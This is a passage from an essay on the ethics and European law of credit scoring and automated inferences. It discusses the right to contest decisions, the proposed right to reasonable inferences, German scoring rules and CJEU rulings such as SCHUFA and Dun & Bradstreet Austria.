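The point matters here because a score is a degree of confidence. *Belief, blame, and inquiry* (2023) answers the objection by arguing that beliefs, unlike degrees of confidence, can wrong people because forming a belief closes an inquiry. By that reasoning, the score of 0.71 does not wrong the applicant, but the lender might by treating the question as closed and refusing to look at six years of rent receipts. Enoch and Spectre could also condemn that refusal, because they accept that people can have moral duties to gather evidence. An applicant can make this complaint without settling the philosophical dispute, but it is only a claim to have evidence considered and does not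 stop the lender from computing the score.

### Being judged as an individual

People who object to a score often say that the lender should have judged them as individuals, which is hard to do literally. In *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), the legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued that even judgements which seem to concern only one person rely on generalisations. The applicant with the rent receipts relies on the generalisation that people who pay their rent reliably tend to repay their loans. A loan officer who trusts a firm handshake also relies on a generalisation, though probably a less well-founded one.

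A right to individual treatment must therefore mean something other than freedom from generalisation. Lippert-Rasmussen (2011), in *"We Are All Different"*, proposed that treating someone as an individual means considering all reasonably available relevant information about them, whether statistical or not. A lender would fail this test if it ignored receipts the applicant had sent in. But it could also pass by collecting far more data about everybody, which is hard to reconcile with the concern for privacy.

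Eidelson (2015), in *Discrimination and Disrespect*, emphasizes autonomy. To treat people as individuals, one must give reasonable weight to evidence of how they have shaped their own lives, and must not treat their choices as already determined by other facts about them. An applicant's six years of rent payments are evidence of this kind, unlike the average repayment rate in their postcode. But facts people did not choose may predict repayment better than facts they did. If a lender relies less on them, either it or its other borrowers must bear the cost of the less accurate forecast.

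Jorgensen (2021), in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, argues that the right to be treated as an individual entitles people to a fair distribution of the burdens and benefits of the rule of law. On this view, the police may make statistical predictions about individuals, but citizens must be able to anticipate which variables count and choose to avoid them. A credit rule that counts missed payments would meet this requirement more easily than one that counts the applicant's place of birth. But a requirement on law enforcement may not apply to lenders, who cannot punish anyone. Announcing the variables may also help people improve their scores without becoming more likely to repay.

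Adams also argues that the state violates a defendant's right to security if it bases a legal judgement on bare statistical evidence. The argument applies even if the statistics are reliable. It covers only the use of the inference in a verdict, so the police could still draw it when deciding where to investigate.

Cen and Raghavan (2022) come closest to the lending case. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Decision Rule* argues that, because even an accurate rule suits some people badly, an organisation should not presume that its rule suits a given person. It should apply the rule only after taking due care to rule out that the person is an exception. How much care is due depends on the harm a mistake could do, how far the rule takes account of the person's circumstances, and how uncertain the prediction is. A shop choosing an advertisement might need hardly any check, while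 a lender refusing a mortgage might have to find out whether its training data include people like the applicant, or whether equally good models disagree about the case.

This right requires the organisation to look for exceptions before anyone complains. But about 710 of the 1,000 applicants who scored 0.71 would have repaid, so in hindsight most of them were exceptions to the refusal. No amount of care would identify them all, and because of the reference class problem, who looks exceptional depends on which facts the lender considers. Cen and Raghavan can reply that they are defending a right to due care, and that a lender can respect this right and still make mistakes. That is a fair answer, but the lender still decides when it has looked hard enough, and it has an interest in stopping early.

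### Self-advocacy and the claim to a hearing

In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) grounds this right in informed self-advocacy, the ability to look after one's own interests within institutions. Someone who depends on a bank or a benefits office needs to be able to plan around its rules and object when officials misapply them. Both are hard without knowing the rules and how they led to a decision, so Vredenburgh argues that institutions owe people explanations. Huang and Grote note that the ability to contest decisions is central to this argument. They also report that some critics doubt whether self-advocacy is enough to establish a right, and think it needs support from a more basic or additional value.

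There is also a practical problem, because an explanation gives the applicant grounds to object but does not oblige the bank to consider the objection. Legal scholars have tried to solve this with due process, the principle that authorities must follow fair procedures before they take something important away from a person. In *The Scored Society*, Citron and Pasquale (2014) warned that scoring systems can turn biased or arbitrary data into stigmatising scores. They proposed letting regulators test these systems and giving individuals a meaningful opportunity to challenge decisions when a score miscategorises them.

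Due process in American constitutional law mainly binds the government, not private lenders, but Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue in *The Right to Contest AI* that a right to contest would still fit a long tradition of due process theory. They classify possible versions of the right by whether the law sets precise rules or broad standards, and by whether it concentrates on procedure or also gives people substantive rights. Under a purely procedural right, the lender could read the tenant's receipts, give its reasons and refuse again, whereas under a substantive right, the tenant might be able to have the refusal overturned because the lender had ignored relevant evidence.

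A claim to a hearing is easier to defend than a ban on the inference because it does not assume that anyone has made a mistake. Courts, for example, hear guilty defendants as well as innocent ones. The main objection is cost, since automated decisions are cheap partly because nobody reviews most of them. The case for a hearing is therefore much stronger for a mortgage than for an advertisement.

### The organisation's side

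A lender might first argue that it is free to form its own judgement, because it is risking its own money and nobody has a right to a loan. Mainz writes the Inference Principle for agents in general, not only individuals, and cites Thomson's view that simply knowing something about a person cannot violate their privacy. If a private citizen may conclude that an acquaintance is a poor credit risk and decline to lend them money, it is not obvious why a bank should have to defend the same conclusion.

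This is a strong reply to people who want to forbid the inference, but a weaker one to people who want to limit its use, because freedom of thought does not include freedom to act on every thought. Mainz similarly distinguishes having racist beliefs, which may violate nobody's rights, from discriminating because of them, which may violate someone's. The comparison with a private citizen also fails when many lenders buy the same score, because a credit bureau that misjudges someone may close off most of their sources of money, while an acquaintance who does so closes off only one.

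Organisations can also complain of a double standard. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli et al., 2019) points out that human decision makers are opaque too. A loan officer cannot describe the brain processes behind a refusal, and people usually accept ordinary reasons, such as the applicant's debts. Accepting this from the officer while demanding a full account of a model's inner workings would be inconsistent. This seems right as an objection to extreme demands for transparency. But people can often appeal against human decisions, and the person hearing the appeal can consider new evidence without knowing what happened in the officer's brain. Holding models and people to the same standard would therefore support allowing appeals in both cases.

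Another objection, which Huang and Grote attribute to Grote and Paulo (2025), is that interpreting explanations of algorithms takes both statistical literacy and knowledge of the field, which most people cannot be expected to have. An applicant who misreads an explanation may contest the wrong thing or give up on a good case. Huang and Grote reply that some explanations are much easier to understand than others. For example, understanding that a higher income would have led to approval takes only "what if" reasoning, which psychologists think children develop somewhere between the ages of five and twelve. Huang and Grote still doubt that such statements often reveal an error.

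The objection is stronger against some challenges than others. Few applicants could show that a model gives the debt ratio too much weight. But the tenant with the receipts only needs to know that the lender did not consider rent, and the tenant knows more about their own rent payments than the lender's statisticians do.

### Individual challenge and system-wide testing

Huang and Grote report that Taylor (2024) and Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) object to a right to explanation because it would demand far more transparency than people expect of service industries, public policy or even good science. These critics conclude that the right needs radical revision or should be dropped. Taylor prefers to judge automated systems by their outcomes. Regulators or independent testers would then assess how a system affects people overall, without waiting for individuals to object.

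Testing a system across many cases is likely to be the only way to find some faults. Huang and Grote mention a case in which developers used the cost of patients' health care as a proxy for how much care the patients needed. Costs can understate the needs of people who have had less treatment. A patient with a low score might find every entry in the file correct and have no reason to suspect a problem, but a tester who compared costs with illness across thousands of patients could see it. The same applies to a rule that treats one group unfairly. *Differences That Make a Difference* describes discrimination as a social practice that follows rules and imposes unreasonable burdens on people, and it is hard to assess a practice from a single refusal.

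Personalised systems make it even harder for people to notice that something is wrong. *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice* argues that profiling can cause "hermeneutical injustice", which means preventing people from making sense of parts of their own experience. One cause is that personalisation separates profiled people from one another. Someone who sees only their own offers and prices cannot easily tell that others get better ones, so they may never think to complain. A right that depends on complaints will tend to help people who have the time and confidence to make them.

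Testing can also miss errors about individuals, because it usually concerns groups. An auditor would find the lender's scores well calibrated and might well approve the model. But if nobody had recorded rent, the auditor could not discover that the tenants with good rent records were safer borrowers than their scores suggested. The tenants themselves have that evidence. Huang and Grote, who leave proof of a model's reliability to experts, cite Dishaw (2025) for the more demanding view that justifying an algorithmic decision means giving the reasons for that particular decision, which takes more than a good audit.

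Kaminski and Urban propose the individual right as an addition to system-wide regulation, and the tenants' case shows why the combination is useful. If enough tenants send in rent receipts, get approved and repay their loans, the lender will have the records it needs to add rent to its model. Later applicants with good rent records would then benefit without contesting anything. That will happen only if the lender tracks successful challenges and looks for patterns in them. Otherwise, it will correct individual refusals but keep making the same mistake about tenants who do not complain.

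## What is the right to reasonable inferences?

A hearing is worth more if the organisation has to meet a standard. Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed one in 2019, the right to reasonable inferences. They want European law to make organisations justify certain inferences before using them widely, and to let people challenge an inference afterwards. They compare this right with the "right to be forgotten" and call it a "right on how to be seen".

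### Inferences as "economy class" data

The proposal responds to gaps in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main personal data law, which took effect in May 2018. The GDPR gives people rights to find out what data an organisation holds about them, to correct or delete the data, to object to their use and to transfer them elsewhere. Wachter and Mittelstadt argue that all these rights are weaker for inferences than for facts people have supplied, often because the organisation can weigh its own interests, such as trade secrets, against the request. They therefore call inferences "economy class" personal data. They find this ironic because they think inferences now pose perhaps the greatest risks of discrimination and invasion of privacy.

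The GDPR also lets people contest some fully automated decisions, but Wachter and Mittelstadt expect this to achieve little against a bad inference. They read the European Court of Justice as limiting data protection law to whether the input data are accurate and lawfully obtained, and leaving other laws to govern how an organisation evaluates people. On this reading, a challenge to the evaluation can succeed only if one of those other laws sets a standard. A rejected job applicant can rely on the law against ethnic discrimination, for example, but a tenant has no comparable rule about how a lender should weigh rent payments. In a 2018 summary of their argument, they add that companies are less likely than public bodies to have binding rules for their decisions.

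### Which inferences the right would cover

The right would cover only "high-risk" inferences, for which Wachter and Mittelstadt give two conditions. The privacy condition is that the inference invades someone's privacy or damages their reputation, or is very likely to. The verifiability condition is that the inference is hard to verify, because it is a prediction or an opinion, and the organisation uses it for an important decision, meaning one with legal or similarly significant effects. They take that phrase from the GDPR. The Article 29 Working Party's examples of such effects include charging people different prices and aiming advertisements at adults in financial difficulty.

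Wachter and Mittelstadt leave open whether an inference must meet one condition or both. Their 2018 summary joins the two with "and". Their 2019 article does the same in one passage, but elsewhere they propose that either condition should be enough to start with, and suggest that requiring both may be too strict. Four examples show how much this choice matters.

| Inference and its use | Privacy condition | Verifiability condition | Covered if one is enough? | Covered if both are needed? |
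|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 0.71 chance of repayment, used to refuse a loan | Probably not met | Met | Yes | Probably not |
| Pregnancy, inferred from purchases to choose advertisements | Met | Not met | Yes | No |
| "Financially irresponsible", a label sold to lenders | Met | Met | Yes | Yes |
| Home ownership, inferred to choose advertisements | Probably not met | Not met | Probably not | No |

If both conditions were necessary, the loan applicant might have no right. The lender could argue that an estimate based on income and debts reveals nothing intimate, and that the lender has not shown the estimate to anyone else. The pregnancy prediction would also fall outside the right, because a test can verify pregnancy. These are two of the main kinds of inference the proposal is meant to address, so it makes more sense if either condition is enough. Wachter and Mittelstadt also mention a third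 possibility, basing the right entirely on whether the effects are significant.

The right would go further than existing rights in two ways. The GDPR's right to contest covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, but the proposed right would also apply when a loan officer made the decision with the help of a score. Wachter and Mittelstadt justify this by arguing that a strange or invasive inference can harm someone's private life however much of the decision is automated. The right would also cover inferences that an organisation obtains from others. A lender that bought a score from a credit bureau would have to justify relying on it, not just show that it had copied the number correctly.

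### Justifying an inference before using it

The organisation would have to give its justification before it deployed the inference "at scale". Wachter and Mittelstadt include this qualification so that developers can still try out a method to learn whether it is reliable. The justification has three parts.

1. **Acceptable data.** The organisation explains why it is acceptable to base the inference on these data, even if they predict well. Wachter and Mittelstadt are concerned about sources such as mouse movements, browsing behaviour and postcodes, which can stand in for sensitive characteristics. Any damage to privacy or reputation must be in proportion to the expected benefit, and the organisation should not be the only judge of that.
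2. **A relevant and acceptable inference.** The organisation explains why the inference suits the purpose. Wachter and Mittelstadt ask, for example, whether someone's Facebook friends are relevant to a loan decision. They also warn that inferring a gambling addiction in order to target advertisements may actively harm the person.
3. **Reliable data and methods.** The organisation shows, for instance through statistical tests, that the data and methods are accurate enough. An introductory passage of the GDPR already asks for appropriate statistical procedures in profiling, and the Council of Europe recommended in 2010 that organisations periodically re-evaluate their statistical inferences.

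The lender in the loan example could easily defend its data, because applicants expect a lender to look at their income, debts and credit history. The inference is relevant too, since a lender has an interest in whether people will repay. If the lender later sold the score to employers, it would need a new argument for using a repayment forecast to choose staff.

Reliability would be harder to show. The lender would need evidence that its scores are calibrated below the threshold, but it has no current repayment records for people at 0.71 because it refuses them all. It could look for records from when the threshold was lower, or approve a random sample of applicants below the threshold and see how many repay. Calibration among approved borrowers would not be enough, because it might not hold below 0.8.

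The organisation would also have to publish or hand over some of this information. At a minimum, Wachter and Mittelstadt want people to know what the organisation intends to infer and why, how much it relies on stand-ins for sensitive characteristics, and whether it uses counterintuitive links, such as one between clicking behaviour and creditworthiness. The tenant could then see which data the lender was trying to justify using, and that rent was not among them.

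### Challenging the inference afterwards

People could then contest the inference itself, as well as any decision based on it. They could object that the data behind it are invasive or unreliable, and send further information that might change the result. The earlier disclosure would help them do this because, as Freiesleben and colleagues explain, a right to contest can become meaningless if people lack the information they need to use it. The researchers also question whether an organisation should automate a decision at all if it cannot give people enough support to contest it.

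Contesting a verifiable inference would be much like correcting input data. If the inference were a prediction, the lender would have to consider the new information but could keep its original conclusion. Wachter and Mittelstadt want to give people a way to find out how an organisation sees them and perhaps persuade it that it is wrong. They say they do not want to take decisions away from private organisations.

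The tenant could therefore send six years of rent receipts and argue that the lender had left out relevant evidence. The lender might raise its estimate from 0.71, approve the loan anyway, or stand by the refusal. The tenant would have a stronger case if the lender had never shown that its model was reliable for people below the threshold, because the lender would then have failed in its own duty.

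Wachter and Mittelstadt do not consider this second stage a radical change. The Working Party already held that people can "rectify" a prediction by supplying information that would alter it, while the Court of Justice took a narrower view of correcting opinions. The new right would settle that disagreement in the person's favour.

### The German rule on scoring

Wachter and Mittelstadt cite section 28b of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act as a precedent. Parliament passed the section in 2009, and it has since lapsed. It covered scoring, which PwC Legal describes in a client briefing as collecting or using a probability of some future behaviour to decide whether to begin, carry out or end a contract with the person. A typical example is a lender's estimate of how likely someone is to repay a loan.

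Section 28b set four conditions:

- The organisation had to use a scientifically recognised statistical method and show that the data were relevant to the prediction.
- It could use only data that it had obtained legally.
- It could not base the prediction solely on the person's address.
- If it used the address at all, it had to tell the person and keep a record of having done so.

The first condition is close to what Wachter and Mittelstadt ask for on relevance and reliability. Section 28b was much weaker on acceptable data. Read literally, its rule on addresses would allow a score based almost entirely on a postcode, as long as the formula included some other input. None of the four conditions let people contest their own scores, so the precedent is stronger support for the duty to justify inferences than for the right to challenge them.

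Even a strict test of statistical relevance would not have satisfied every critic. ULD (2008), the data protection authority of the state of Schleswig-Holstein, objected that scoring merely assumes that a characteristic causes the behaviour. It called the result a "statistical prejudice" and compared it with older prejudices against foreigners or other religions. But a characteristic can predict something without causing it. Mukundan and colleagues point out that doctors can use a symptom to diagnose a disease even though the symptom is an effect of the disease. The authority's complaint is more persuasive as an argument about which data are acceptable, because people might object to a lender using postcodes even if it proved that they predict repayment.

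Section 31 of a later version of the act, translated in DATUREX's *Protection of commercial transactions in the case of scoring and credit reports*, kept similar conditions. Germany replaced it on 20 November 2026 with section 37a. The German parliament's legal affairs committee gives the new text in its report, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026). Section 37a allows organisations to make automated decisions using scores, but on stricter terms. It keeps the test of statistical relevance and forbids the use of certain data, including age, sex, names, addresses, data from social networks, and payments into and out of bank accounts. An organisation that calculates scores must also tell people, on request, which data and criteria it used, which criteria had the most weight, how much the score can show, and who received it.

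A person can then contest the decision, explain their point of view and have a human decide. This brings German law closer to the two-stage proposal, though the right is to contest the decision rather than the score. The ban on payment data also prevents a lender from using bank records to count reliable rent payments in the tenant's favour when calculating the score. The tenant could presumably still show the receipts to the person reviewing the refusal, since the ban applies only to scores.

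Parliament was less willing to restrict what a credit bureau can conclude from permitted data. In June 2026 the Bundestag (2026) turned down a petition that would have allowed bureaus to lower a score only if they had a specific negative record about the person.

### Whether "reasonable" is a usable test

Wachter and Mittelstadt do not define exactly how accurate a method must be or which data are unacceptable. They describe their list of topics as preliminary and say that each sector will need its own debate. An organisation could test whether a method is reliable, but no test will show whether it is acceptable to judge borrowers by their friends. The 2018 summary had less of this difficulty because its three questions covered only relevance and reliability. The 2019 article added the requirement that the data and the inference be "normatively acceptable", which makes the right more ambitious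 and its outcome harder to predict.

Snyder Caron and Gupta (2020), in *Response to Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada Consultation Proposals*, warned that uncertainty about what a general law reasonably expects can raise costs for businesses and society. They also thought that companies could follow broad principles to the letter and still evade their spirit, and preferred detailed rules for each industry. They were writing about privacy law in general, but the same concern applies to a right whose main term is "reasonable".

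The German rules suggest a partial answer. Legislators made reliability a legal test by requiring a recognised statistical method, and they dealt with acceptability in section 37a by listing forbidden data. A list is clearer than a general standard, but it cannot cover every new source of data, and it excludes the listed data even when they would help the person.

### A hearing without power over the result

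Wachter and Mittelstadt criticise the GDPR's existing right to contest as merely procedural, yet their own proposal also lets an organisation listen to a person and change nothing. The proposal partly addresses this by making the duty to justify legally binding. A lender that could not show its scores were reliable would be in breach, even if it had listened to the tenant. But a lender with a good justification could still refuse the tenant, even if the receipts were strong evidence that this forecast was too low.

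Mukundan and colleagues build on the proposal to try to close this gap. They would require an organisation to prepare a "Validity Case", a written account of the evidence for each claim it makes about people and the uses that evidence supports. If the evidence is too weak, the organisation would have to find more, use the claim for fewer purposes or stop relying on it. The person reviewing a challenge would need the authority to disregard an unsupported output and correct the decision. In their hiring example, an assessor would make the employer withdraw the label of poor diligence. The assessor would also prohibit automatic rejections until the employer had shown that the retention forecast applied to new applicants and that rejecting people on that basis was justified.

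This version would give the tenant a reviewer who could reverse the refusal, but the receipts alone would not decide the outcome. Mukundan and colleagues accept that new evidence about an applicant does not automatically give a new probability. Such evidence may show that the original comparison was inadequate, in which case the organisation must explain whether the forecast still applies. They also acknowledge that nobody has tested whether the Validity Case would lead to better decisions or effective remedies.

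Cen and Raghavan, in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022), would require decision-makers to do more before they decide. They cite the idea of high-risk inferences as one way to judge how much harm a decision could do. Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposal would let the lender justify its model once for all applicants, whereas Cen and Raghavan's would require it to consider whether the model is good enough for each applicant. Sometimes the uncertainty would be too great to justify the harm. This would protect the applicant better but burden the lender more.

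### Whether existing duties are enough

Wachter and Mittelstadt think a new right is needed even though the GDPR already requires organisations to process data fairly and accurately, for a specified purpose, and without using more than they need. They find these duties promising but insufficient. The GDPR does not define fairness, and some scholars think it mainly requires organisations to inform people. The European Data Protection Board, which replaced the Working Party, connects fairness with what people can reasonably expect. Wachter and Mittelstadt reply that people may come to expect an unjustified practice simply because it is common. Organisations also choose their own purposes, often in very broad terms, and the duties of accuracy and relevance seem to apply only to input data.

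Some regulators have read the existing law more generously. According to LfDI Baden-Württemberg (2021), the data protection authority of another German state, a score is lawful only if it rests on correct facts and enough data, uses data that are suitable under a scientific method, and assesses the person individually. The organisation must also be able to give comprehensible reasons. That comes close to a duty to make reasonable inferences. But Germany had a special rule on scoring at the time, so this reading is weak evidence that the GDPR's general duties would impose the same requirements elsewhere, or on inferences other than scores.

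*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar argument about Indian law. In its example, a woman gives her name and address to apply for a loan, and an AI agent infers her sex and that she lives in a small town. The book argues that this inference is already unlawful because she agreed to the use of her data for the loan, not for classifying her by sex. India's data protection board has not yet ruled on the argument. Even if it succeeds, it will help only against inferences that fall outside the stated purpose. Estimating the tenant's chance of repayment falls within that purpose, because it is part of deciding whether to grant the loan the tenant asked for.

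### Groups, businesses and free expression

Like other rights that depend on individual complaints, this one can miss harm to groups. Wachter and Mittelstadt recognise that companies can build profiles from anonymous data or other people's data, and that people cannot use their data protection rights against a profile until a company applies it to them. Their example is a shopping trolley that suggests products based on its contents and how fast the customer is pushing it, which can influence customers without identifying them. Wachter and Mittelstadt want the law to depend more on how organisations use data and what effects this has, and less on whether the data identify someone. But they do not propose giving people rights over data that nobody has applied to them.

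The duty to justify protects groups better than the right to challenge does. If a lender had to justify its use of postcodes before launching a model, the justification would have to cover every applicant, including those who would never complain. This protection depends on someone checking the justification. Wachter and Mittelstadt suggest that the check could be part of the impact assessments the GDPR already requires for some projects, provided that outsiders review them. Mukundan and colleagues also propose reconsidering similar cases after launch when one challenge reveals a fault in the system.

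The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects organisations' freedom to conduct a business, and a company might also claim that its opinion of a customer is a form of expression. Wachter and Mittelstadt accept that the new right must be balanced against these freedoms and against trade secrets. They therefore reject the simpler solution of letting people veto the models organisations build. The free-expression argument seems stronger for a company that publishes its opinion of someone than for a lender that privately uses a score to refuse a loan.

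In February, Bitkom (2026), a German digital industry association, commented on a draft of section 37a. It supported the aim of legal certainty but opposed the absolute ban on using address and account data, arguing that the ban endangered established methods of preventing fraud and went against consumers' interests. Parliament kept the ban. Under Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposal, a lender could have argued that addresses help to detect false identities, and a regulator could have accepted them for that purpose while rejecting them as evidence of creditworthiness. In this respect a duty to justify is easier on businesses than a list of forbidden data, although they would not know in advance which justifications a regulator would accept.

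## What can a person challenge under European law?

The right to reasonable inferences is only a proposal, so a person in Europe who objects to a score has to use the rights already in the GDPR. How far those rights reach depends largely on four rulings by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), about an immigration file, an accountancy exam, a refused loan and a refused phone contract. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on the phone case, a national court asks the CJEU what EU law means and then decides the dispute itself. The CJEU's answer binds that court and any other national court that faces the same question.

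### The GDPR's rights, applied to one refusal

The tenant in the loan example has an accurate file and six years of rent payments that the model did not use. Four GDPR rights might help the tenant.

| Right | What a person can demand | What the tenant could get from it |
|---|---|---|
| Access (Article 15) | A copy of their data and, for automated decisions, "meaningful information about the logic involved" | The figure of 0.71, and an account of which inputs produced it |
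| Rectification (Article 16) | Correction of inaccurate data and completion of incomplete data | Perhaps a note about the rent on file |
| Objection (Article 21) | An end to some uses of their data, unless the organisation has compelling reasons to continue | Perhaps an end to scoring by a credit bureau |
| Human intervention and contesting (Article 22) | Review by a person, and a chance to argue against an automated decision | Someone at the lender who has to consider the receipts |

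The lender can accept or refuse the tenant's request to complete the file, depending on what it keeps the file for. Even if it accepts, adding a note to the file will not change the score.

The right to object applies when an organisation relies on its own legitimate interests or on a public task, as a credit bureau might. It would probably not help against a lender processing the tenant's own loan application. Objections to direct marketing are stronger, because the person needs no reason and the organisation has to stop. A woman could use this right against a retailer that has labelled her as pregnant to send her advertisements. But an objection only ends the processing. If a borrower persuades a bureau to stop scoring them, lenders may be no more willing to lend to them without a score.

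Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must include its own suitable safeguards.

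### An immigration file and an exam script

A person can use the rights of access and rectification against an inference only if the inference counts as their personal data. The Court first considered a similar question in a dispute about Dutch residence permits. Case officers wrote an internal document, called a minute, to explain a proposed decision to a senior colleague. It contained the applicant's details and an analysis of how the law applied to them. Until July 2009 applicants could have a copy on request. The minister then ended the practice because it made too much work, applicants often misread the analysis, and officers had started to write less down. YS, whose application had failed, went to court to get the minute. So did M and S, who had received permits but no reasons for the decisions.

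The CJEU ruled partly against all three applicants in *YS v Minister voor Immigratie, Integratie en Asiel* (2014). It held that facts such as an applicant's nationality and religion were personal data, but that the legal analysis was not. In the Court's view, the analysis was information about how the authority had applied the law, and an applicant could not check it for accuracy or have it rectified. The Court added that data protection law does not give people a general right to see administrative documents. The applicants were entitled to a full summary of their data, which did not have to include the officer's reasoning.

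If a credit score were like that analysis, people would have no right even to see it. But three years later, the Court took a broader view in a case brought by Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland. Nowak had failed an accounting exam and challenged the result without success. He then asked the accountancy institute for all his personal data. It sent him 17 documents but withheld his exam script, and the Irish data protection commissioner refused to investigate.

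In *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), the CJEU held that personal data include opinions and assessments that relate to a person through their content, purpose or effect. Nowak's exam answers met this test, and so did the examiner's comments on them. A credit score also meets it, because its content is an assessment of one person and its effect may be a refusal of credit.

Nowak could not use the right of rectification to improve his answers, though. The Court held that the accuracy of data depends on why the organisation collected them. An exam is meant to show what a candidate knew on the day, and the candidate's mistakes are part of that. The Court gave three examples of inaccuracy: the institute mixes up two candidates' scripts, it loses part of a script, or a comment does not accurately record the examiner's evaluation.

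The last example shows that the Court was prepared to allow correction of only a small part of an assessment. A candidate can have the file corrected if it records an answer as "poor" when the examiner thought it was good, but this part of the ruling doesn't help a candidate whose examiner wrongly thought the answer was poor. Likewise, a borrower could have a bureau's file corrected if it gave their chance of repayment as 0.17 when the model had produced 0.71, but would find it much harder to have the 0.71 itself corrected.

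An applicant could still rely on the Court's reference to purpose. The lender keeps the file to estimate whether this applicant will repay, and for that purpose a file without six years of rent payments is arguably incomplete. PANELFIT's *Right to Rectification*, a guide for researchers, says the right covers only objective and factual data, such as the spelling of a name. The Article 29 Working Party reads the right more broadly, to include predictions, but neither reading binds a court.

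### When a score is itself a decision

In the next case, a lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and demanded that it delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to disclose the inputs and their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It also argued that it made no decisions, because it only passed information to its customers, who decided whom to deal with.

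This argument would have left OQ with little to contest. Article 22 lets a person contest a decision, and if the lender made the only decision, the bureau's calculation was only preparation for it. The lender could say that it did not know how the bureau had arrived at the number.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), generally known as the SCHUFA ruling, the CJEU rejected the argument and found that all three conditions in Article 22 were met. The word "decision" is broad enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. The calculation was automated profiling. It also significantly affected OQ, because the German court had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse consumers' loan applications in almost all cases. Calculating a score is therefore itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract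 with the person.

Contesting a decision can thus mean contesting an inference. The ruling also makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by adding a person at the end of the process. Suppose a loan officer signs every refusal but rarely departs from the bureau's score. The lender might argue that its own decision is not solely automated, but the bureau would still have made an automated decision when it calculated the score.

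The CJEU treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. A bureau must therefore qualify for one of the three exceptions before it scores anyone in this way. If it relies on a national law, that law must require appropriate statistical methods, as well as measures to correct inaccuracies, keep the risk of error low and prevent discrimination. People must also be able to obtain human intervention and challenge the decision. The German court doubted that section 31 of the country's data protection act was enough, because it regulated the use of scores but not their calculation. The new section 37a covers both use and calculation.

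The ruling leaves some practical problems. The Court did not say how much weight a lender must give a score before it "draws strongly" on it, and a lender that combines the score with a dozen other inputs might deny that it does. Bureaus also seldom have the evidence an applicant wants considered. The tenant could send rent receipts to the lender, which may not know the bureau's formula, or to the bureau, which knows the formula but doesn't decide on the loan. SCHUFA told the Court that it had already deleted the disputed score, but a bureau that deletes a score can still produce the same result again by the same method.

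### A phone contract for €10 a month

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month contract with a woman identified as CK. Dun & Bradstreet Austria had assessed her credit standing automatically and found it too poor. When CK asked Dun & Bradstreet about this, it sent her information, including a score, which suggested that her credit standing was very good.

The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain its logic. The company went to court, citing trade secrets, and lost in October 2019. It had told CK only that its method gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It provided nothing more after the judgment, but the city authority responsible for enforcement decided that the company had done enough. CK challenged that decision before the Vienna Administrative Court, which asked an expert what a proper explanation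 would contain. The expert listed CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to CK on each factor, and the ranges within which different data would receive the same value. To let CK check this information, the expert also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to list the scores it had produced under the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), the CJEU confirmed a right to an explanation of automated decisions. The company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result, even if the system is complex. The explanation is mainly meant to let the person express a view and contest the decision, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons for it. It must therefore be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of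 every step is enough.

The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation. The lender in the loan example could tell the tenant that a debt ratio of 20 per cent would have led to approval. The tenant could do little with that fact alone, since the ratio of 30 per cent is correct. But the Court also held that people must be able to understand which of their data the company used. The tenant would then learn that the lender had not used rent data, and could object to that specifically.

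Langenbucher and Bauer, in *Explaining Credit Scores*, doubt that the ruling helps consumers. Several counterfactual explanations may be true of the same refusal, and if only the scoring company has access to the model, it can choose the ones that make the model look best. For example, the lender could mention the debt ratio and leave out that an applicant with the same finances but a longer credit history would have been approved. The consumer could not easily detect the omission. They also argue that a formula most consumers cannot follow would still be useful to an expert acting for them, and that the Court overlooked this. They want a neutral body, probably a regulator, to examine the model and produce standard explanations.

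The concern about selective explanations seems right, but it is less clear that the Court has ruled out scrutiny by experts. It held that a formula alone is not a sufficient explanation. A national court could still order a company to disclose the formula as well as an explanation, though consumers cannot count on that.

CK's case also shows how long a person may have to litigate to get an explanation. More than five years passed between the Austrian judgment against Dun & Bradstreet and the European ruling. By then, CK had won only a clearer right to know why the company had judged her a poor risk for a €10-a-month phone contract. The case did not cover the phone company's own decision or the minimum score it presumably required.

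### How courts weigh trade secrets

SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet both relied on trade secrecy, with some legal basis. Under the GDPR's introductory passages, access to personal data should not harm trade secrets, but companies should not withhold all information for that reason. Austrian law went further and generally excluded access that would put a company's trade secrets at risk.

The CJEU held that EU law does not allow such a rule, because a country cannot fix in advance the outcome of a balancing test that depends on the facts of each case. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. It can order full or partial disclosure, but no more than the person needs for an effective remedy. Where possible, it should look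 for a way to inform the person without revealing the secret. The same procedure applies when an explanation would include other people's data, as the list of scores proposed by the Austrian expert might.

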